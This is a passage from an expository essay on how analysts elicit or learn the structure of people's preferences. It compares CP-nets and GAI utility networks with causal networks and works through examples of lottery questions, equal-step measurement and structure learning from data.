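It therefore makes sense to ask people to include any link they are unsure about. An unneeded arrow in a CP-net is harmless as long as the person gives the same ranking in every row of the table. But each additional yes/no parent doubles the number of rows, so a feature with five parents needs 32 rankings. Tired or confused people may fill in some rows wrongly, introducing dependences that don't exist.

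Zitis's results contain a weak hint of this. The thesis gives a clear number of arrows for nine of his 12 participants. For the other three, it reports different numbers of arrows leaving and arriving at features, which is impossible. The five networks with seven arrows or fewer matched 198 of 290 choices (68%), while the four with eight or more matched 149 of 270 (55%). Some of the difference comes from Participant 12, without whom the first figure falls to 64%. Nine people are too few to show that extra arrows made the networks worse, and participants with complicated tastes may have been harder to predict.

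### Do people describe causes any better?

If people describe causes as badly as they describe their preferences, it would be unfair to reject utility networks for relying on such descriptions. Shoham's main evidence that causality helps is that most of the Bayesian networks people build match intuitive ideas of cause and effect. That suggests people think about causes when they draw arrows, but not that their arrows are correct. Someone might find a network easy to draw because they had overlooked many of the causes.

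Psychologists have studied causal judgment a great deal, but mostly without asking people to describe a system they already know. According to *Teaching the Normative Theory of Causal Reasoning*, nearly all research on how people learn about causes uses participants with no training in the theory of causal networks. Almost all of these studies show participants the results of a series of trials and record how their beliefs change. An engineer who draws a network of a familiar machine relies on years of experience and may never look at a table of trials. These studies are therefore weak evidence about how accurate the engineer's network is.

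The same distinctions apply to causal networks. A machine may lack a simple causal structure, its engineer may describe the structure incorrectly, and the description may change from week to week. A figure such as Zitis's 60% can't be compared with a general belief that experts are good at identifying causes. We would need the experts' success rate on predictions of similar difficulty, and a comparison with networks without arrows.

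Mistakes are easier to find in causal networks than in utility networks. According to Bacchus and Grove, people judge which variables are independent, often by thinking about causes, and the probabilities can then be learned from data. The same data can reveal a missing arrow. For example, the homeowner's network might have no arrow from Earthquake to John's call. If John in fact calls more often during earthquakes even when the alarm is silent, the records will show it. For utilities, the person usually has to supply the numbers as well as the structure, and the only evidence against a mistaken answer is what the same person says or does at another time.

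Other people can also check a causal network. If two engineers draw different networks of the same machine, at least one has left something out or added something that doesn't belong, and they can run an experiment to find out which. Two diners who draw different preference networks may both be right, because each is describing their own preferences.

A fair comparison would give the same people both tasks with the same material. They could draw one network of how a car's features affect its resale price and another of how those features affect which other features they want. The experimenter would test the first against actual sales and the second against each person's choices between cars that differ only in the listed features. The main measure for both would be how much the arrows improved the predictions. If the arrows helped with prices but not with choices, that would support the idea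 that causes give people a guide they lack when describing their preferences.

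## Asking smaller questions and inferring structure from choices

When people can't draw an accurate network of their preferences, an analyst can ask them about small parts of it or try to infer the structure from their answers. Asking about every outcome is rarely practical. In *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013, first presented in 2000), Chajewska and Koller describe interviews about prenatal testing that covered only about ten outcomes an hour, so the 66 plausible outcomes would take more than six hours. Interviewers also told them that people contradict themselves much more often as they tire.

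### Four questions for a diner

Gonzales and Perny's procedures start from a GAI network that the analyst already has. Take the diner whose preferences form a chain from wine to main course to dessert. The best of the eight menus is meat with red wine and ice cream, and the worst is fish with red wine and ice cream. With red wine and ice cream as reference values, as before, Fishburn's formula is

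u(main, wine, dessert) = u(main, wine, ice cream) + u(main, red, dessert) − u(main, red, ice cream)

The right-hand side involves only six menus, two of which are the best and the worst. For each of the other four, the analyst asks what chance of the best menu, with the worst otherwise, would be as good as having this menu for certain. Gonzales and Perny use questions of this kind, which are simple lotteries over complete outcomes, in their 2004 procedure. If the worst menu has utility 0 and the best has 7, the diner's answers are:

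| Menu for certain | Equally good chance of the best menu | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Meat, white, ice cream | 3/7 | 3 |
| Fish, white, ice cream | 4/7 | 4 |
| Meat, red, cake | 6/7 | 6 |
| Fish, red, cake | 1/7 | 1 |

The formula gives the other two utilities. Meat with white wine and cake is worth 3 + 6 − 7 = 2, and fish with white wine and cake is worth 4 + 1 − 0 = 5. The reduction here is small, but with ten options for each attribute, the formula needs the utilities of only 190 of the 1,000 menus.

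These questions are possible because the reference values tie every table entry to complete menus, which the diner can compare.

All of this assumes the chain is right. The analyst can test it by asking about a menu whose value the formula has already predicted. If the diner says that meat with white wine and cake is as good as a 3/7 chance of the best menu, instead of the predicted 2/7, then either he made a mistake or wine and dessert interact after all. Chajewska and Koller recommend asking each new person a few redundant questions like this.

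### Measuring without lotteries

Answers about lotteries also reflect a person's attitude to risk. Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz (2007) therefore argue, in *Réseaux GAI pour la prise de décision*, that analysts shouldn't use the resulting utilities for choices between outcomes that are certain. For such choices, Gonzales and Perny had already developed a procedure that measures one attribute in equal steps against another.

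Suppose a traveller's interest in a hotel balcony and in hiring a car both depend on whether the hotel is in the city or on the coast, but the balcony and the car don't otherwise interact. The analyst could proceed as follows:

1. For the city hotel, ask what size of balcony without a car would be as good as a day's car hire without a balcony. The traveller says 4 square metres. Then ask what size without a car would be as good as 4 square metres with one. The traveller says 10. Going from 0 to 4 and from 4 to 10 are therefore worth the same, and each counts as one city unit.
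2. Ask the same questions about the coast hotel. The answers are 3 and 7 square metres, which gives two coast units.
3. Compare the units by matching hotels without a car. The traveller finds the city hotel with no balcony as good as the coast hotel with 3 square metres, and the city hotel with 10 as good as the coast hotel with 7. Two city units therefore equal one coast unit.
4. Keep the balcony at zero and measure car hire in the same way. One more question, matching a balcony against a period of car hire, puts both tables on the same scale.

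Having no balcony is the reference value, so it scores zero in both locations. Any preference for the city or the coast itself therefore goes into the second table. The method needs attributes that vary finely enough for the traveller to find exact matches. Gonzales and Perny suggest adding imaginary values where the real ones are too few.

### Leaving attributes out of the question

Both procedures ask about complete outcomes, which become hard to compare when there are many attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier put the limit at about five or six attributes in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012, first presented in 2007). They had shown in 2005 that most questions can be much shorter.

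Their method asks about one group of attributes at a time and fixes only the neighbours, the attributes that share another group with a member of this one. Take the traveller for whom each of ten evenings out adds 2 to utility and each consecutive pair subtracts 0.5, so that the groups are pairs of neighbouring evenings. To learn about the fourth and fifth evenings, the analyst can ask:

"Suppose you are staying in on the third and sixth evenings. You can either go out on the fourth but not the fifth, or take a gamble in which you go out on both or neither. What chance of going out on both would make the two options equally good?"

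Going out on both evenings is worth 3.5 and going out on one is worth 2, so the answer is 2/3.5 = 4/7. The question can leave out the other six evenings because they add the same amount to each option, whatever the traveller does on them. In the diner's chain of three attributes, nothing can be left out, because the remaining attribute is always a neighbour.

Local answers give only relative values within each group. To put the groups on one scale, the analyst needs at most two questions about complete outcomes for each group, or one if the reference outcome is the worst possible. The traveller's reference outcome, staying in every evening, is the worst, so nine questions are enough. One of them would compare going out only on the fourth and fifth evenings with a gamble between going out every evening (15.5) and never (0). The traveller would find the two equally good when the gamble's chance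 of going out every evening is 3.5/15.5, or about 0.23.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested the local questions on a model of car rental with 26 attributes and more than 61 billion possible configurations. The model has 13 groups of at most five attributes and 378 numbers to learn. Their program asks yes/no questions, each chosen for the largest expected improvement in its recommendation. In simulations with 30 utility functions for each of three types of prior information, 50 of these questions cut the error by at least half, while even 100 random questions cut it by at most 20%. The program started with the values that put the groups on one scale, so these figures don't count the longer questions needed to find those values.

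The method in the 2007 paper needs no prior probabilities. Its program is designed to reduce the largest loss the person could suffer from its recommendation, given the answers so far. In the car-rental model, most of its strategies reduced this loss from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The paper also covers a database of 186 flats, with eight attributes in five groups. Only strategies that included some questions about complete outcomes removed the possible loss altogether.

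All these users were simulated, and their utility functions had exactly the structure the program assumed. The results show how quickly the program can fill in a correct structure, but not whether a real person's preferences have that structure. Braziunas and Boutilier call a suitable structure a prerequisite in the first paper and take it as given in the second. The first method also includes no question whose answer could contradict earlier answers, so it can't detect when the structure is wrong.

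### Finding structure in a database

Chajewska and Koller tried to find the structure itself. They thought that asking people for it would be difficult, because the utility of a single attribute's value means little until one assumes values for the others, so they searched for patterns in utilities that many people had already given.

They treat a person's utilities as random variables drawn from a population made up of a few hidden groups. Everyone in a group has a utility function with the same terms, but the values of those terms are normally distributed across its members. The interview adds random error. The program starts without information about who belongs to which group or which attributes interact.

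The program starts with some structure and tries small changes, such as adding an attribute to a term, removing one or creating a new term. After each change, it refits the numbers and estimates how probable the recorded utilities would be under the new structure, averaged over all the values its numbers might have. Unnecessary terms lower this score because they spread the probability over many patterns that did not occur. The program keeps changes that raise the score and restarts from random points to avoid getting stuck on a structure that small changes can't improve.

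The real data came from women at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. Of 70 women, 51 completed the interview, in which they assessed 22 outcomes by two methods. The outcomes had five attributes: the test used, whether the fetus had Down's syndrome, whether the pregnancy was lost, what the woman knew about the fetus, and whether she could have a later pregnancy. An earlier linear regression had found no additive structure. For both interview methods, the best-scoring model divided the women into three groups. Chajewska and Koller found some of the links between attributes intuitive, such as those between pregnancy loss, Down's syndrome and future pregnancy, but said the sample was too small to establish the true structure.

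For the real women, they report which structures scored best, not how well these predicted further answers. Their evidence on accuracy comes from artificial data with three attributes and 12 outcomes, where they knew the right structure:

| Groups of people | True structure | Sample size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Sum of one-attribute terms | 2 or fewer | Correct |
| One | Chain of two overlapping terms | 100 to 750 | Correct |
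| One | All attributes interact | 200 to 500 | Correct |
| Two | Various | 10 to 100 | Always one group with a plain sum and one where everything interacts |
| Two | Various | 1,000 to 5,000 | Correct, or wrong about one attribute in one term |

The fourth row weakens one of their conclusions about the women. Models that gave the groups different structures scored higher than models that gave them all the same one, which Chajewska and Koller took as support for real differences between groups. But in the artificial data, samples of 10 to 100 always showed such a difference, even when none existed. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, since the women assessed more outcomes, but 51 people in three groups is still a very small sample for this method.

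*Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* uses ANOVA, a decomposition from statistics, to find the interactions. ANOVA splits a function into an overall average, an effect for each attribute and effects for combinations of attributes. In the health and wealth table, the average utility is 2. Health raises or lowers it by 1.5 and wealth by 1, and the combination adds 0.5 when the agent has both or neither and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. For someone who is healthy and wealthy, this gives 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5. The averages fix the terms, as reference values did in the diner example. The method favours descriptions with few non-zero effects, so with limited data it may leave out a weak interaction that the person has.

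### Learning arrows from comparisons

A program can also find the arrows of a CP-net by asking a person to compare outcomes that differ in one attribute. Suppose cars have eight attributes with two possible values each, and one of them is colour, which is red or black. The program shows the person both colours of one car, and the person prefers red. It then shows both colours of another car, with the opposite value of each of the seven other attributes, and the person prefers black. At least one of those seven attributes must have an arrow to colour.

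To find a feature that affects the colour preference, the program gives the first car four of the second car's features and asks about colour again. If the person now prefers black, one of those four features matters. If not, one of the other three does. The program keeps dividing the features this way and finds a parent in at most three questions.

Showing that an arrow is absent takes far more work. Even if the person has always preferred red so far, the preference might reverse for just one of the 2⁷ = 128 combinations of the other features. Limiting the number of parents makes the problem easier. If colour has at most one parent, the two opposite cars are enough to show whether it has any. If colour can have two parents, comparing those cars may fail to reveal them. For example, someone might want red for open-roofed supercars and closed-roofed affordable cars, and black for the rest.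 They would then answer "red" for both an open-roofed supercar and its opposite.

Records of ordinary choices rarely contain such comparisons, because real products differ in several ways at once. People's choices may also be unstable, as in Papageorgiou's experiment, or fit no CP-net. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* uses GAI models rather than CP-nets because they can represent more rankings. But a GAI model with all the attributes in one group can fit any ranking, so a good fit is informative only if the groups are small.

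### What the answers leave open

Rankings can show that a structure is too simple. Gonzales and colleagues describe three diners who rank the same eight menus. The first always prefers meat to fish, red wine to white and cake to ice cream, and a sum of one-attribute terms fits this ranking. The second cares most about matching the wine to the main course, then about having meat, then about having cake. No such sum fits this ranking, because the diner prefers meat to fish when the wine is red and fish to meat when it is white. The third is the diner in the chain example.

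Rankings can't rule out a more complicated structure. We could score the second diner's menus from 7 down to 0, with one table for main course and wine and a separate term that adds 1 for cake. If we raise the top menu, meat with red wine and cake, from 7 to 8, the ranking stays the same. But cake now adds 2 to meat with red wine and 1 to every other combination, so all three attributes interact.

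A question about lotteries can distinguish the two. One lottery gives equal chances of the top menu and of fish with white wine and ice cream. The other swaps the desserts between these two menus. If the top menu is worth 7, both lotteries have an expected utility of 5.5. If it is worth 8, the first lottery's expected utility rises to 6, so the diner prefers it.

Sometimes the data lack the outcomes needed to tell one preference structure from another. If a restaurant always serves red wine with meat and white with fish, a customer's orders never show whether they care about the match. Someone who likes meat and red wine separately will order the same dinner as someone who likes meat and wants the right wine with it. Many models that infer desires from behaviour simply assume a structure. *Learning Structured Preferences* describes earlier models that assume a ranking of goals or a weighted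 sum of an object's features.

Combining people's answers can hide structure too. Suppose half of a group of hosts think that having Ann and Ben together adds 2 to a party, and the other half think it takes away 2. The average interaction is zero, even though every host has one. Chajewska and Koller's model avoids this mistake by giving each person their own numbers. Neslo and Cooke (2010), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, argue that a model of stakeholders' preferences should describe how utility functions vary across a population, because observation can bring people's probabilities into agreement but not their utilities. They also had difficulty finding any tests of such models on data not used to build them.

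A person might not endorse a structure even if it predicts their new choices well. If a man buys cigarettes mainly when he buys coffee, a program will link the two, and may predict his purchases accurately as a result. If he is trying to quit, he could agree that the link describes his habits and still object to a program that offers him cigarettes whenever he orders coffee. An analyst would have to ask him about the link, but that asks much less of him than drawing the whole network.
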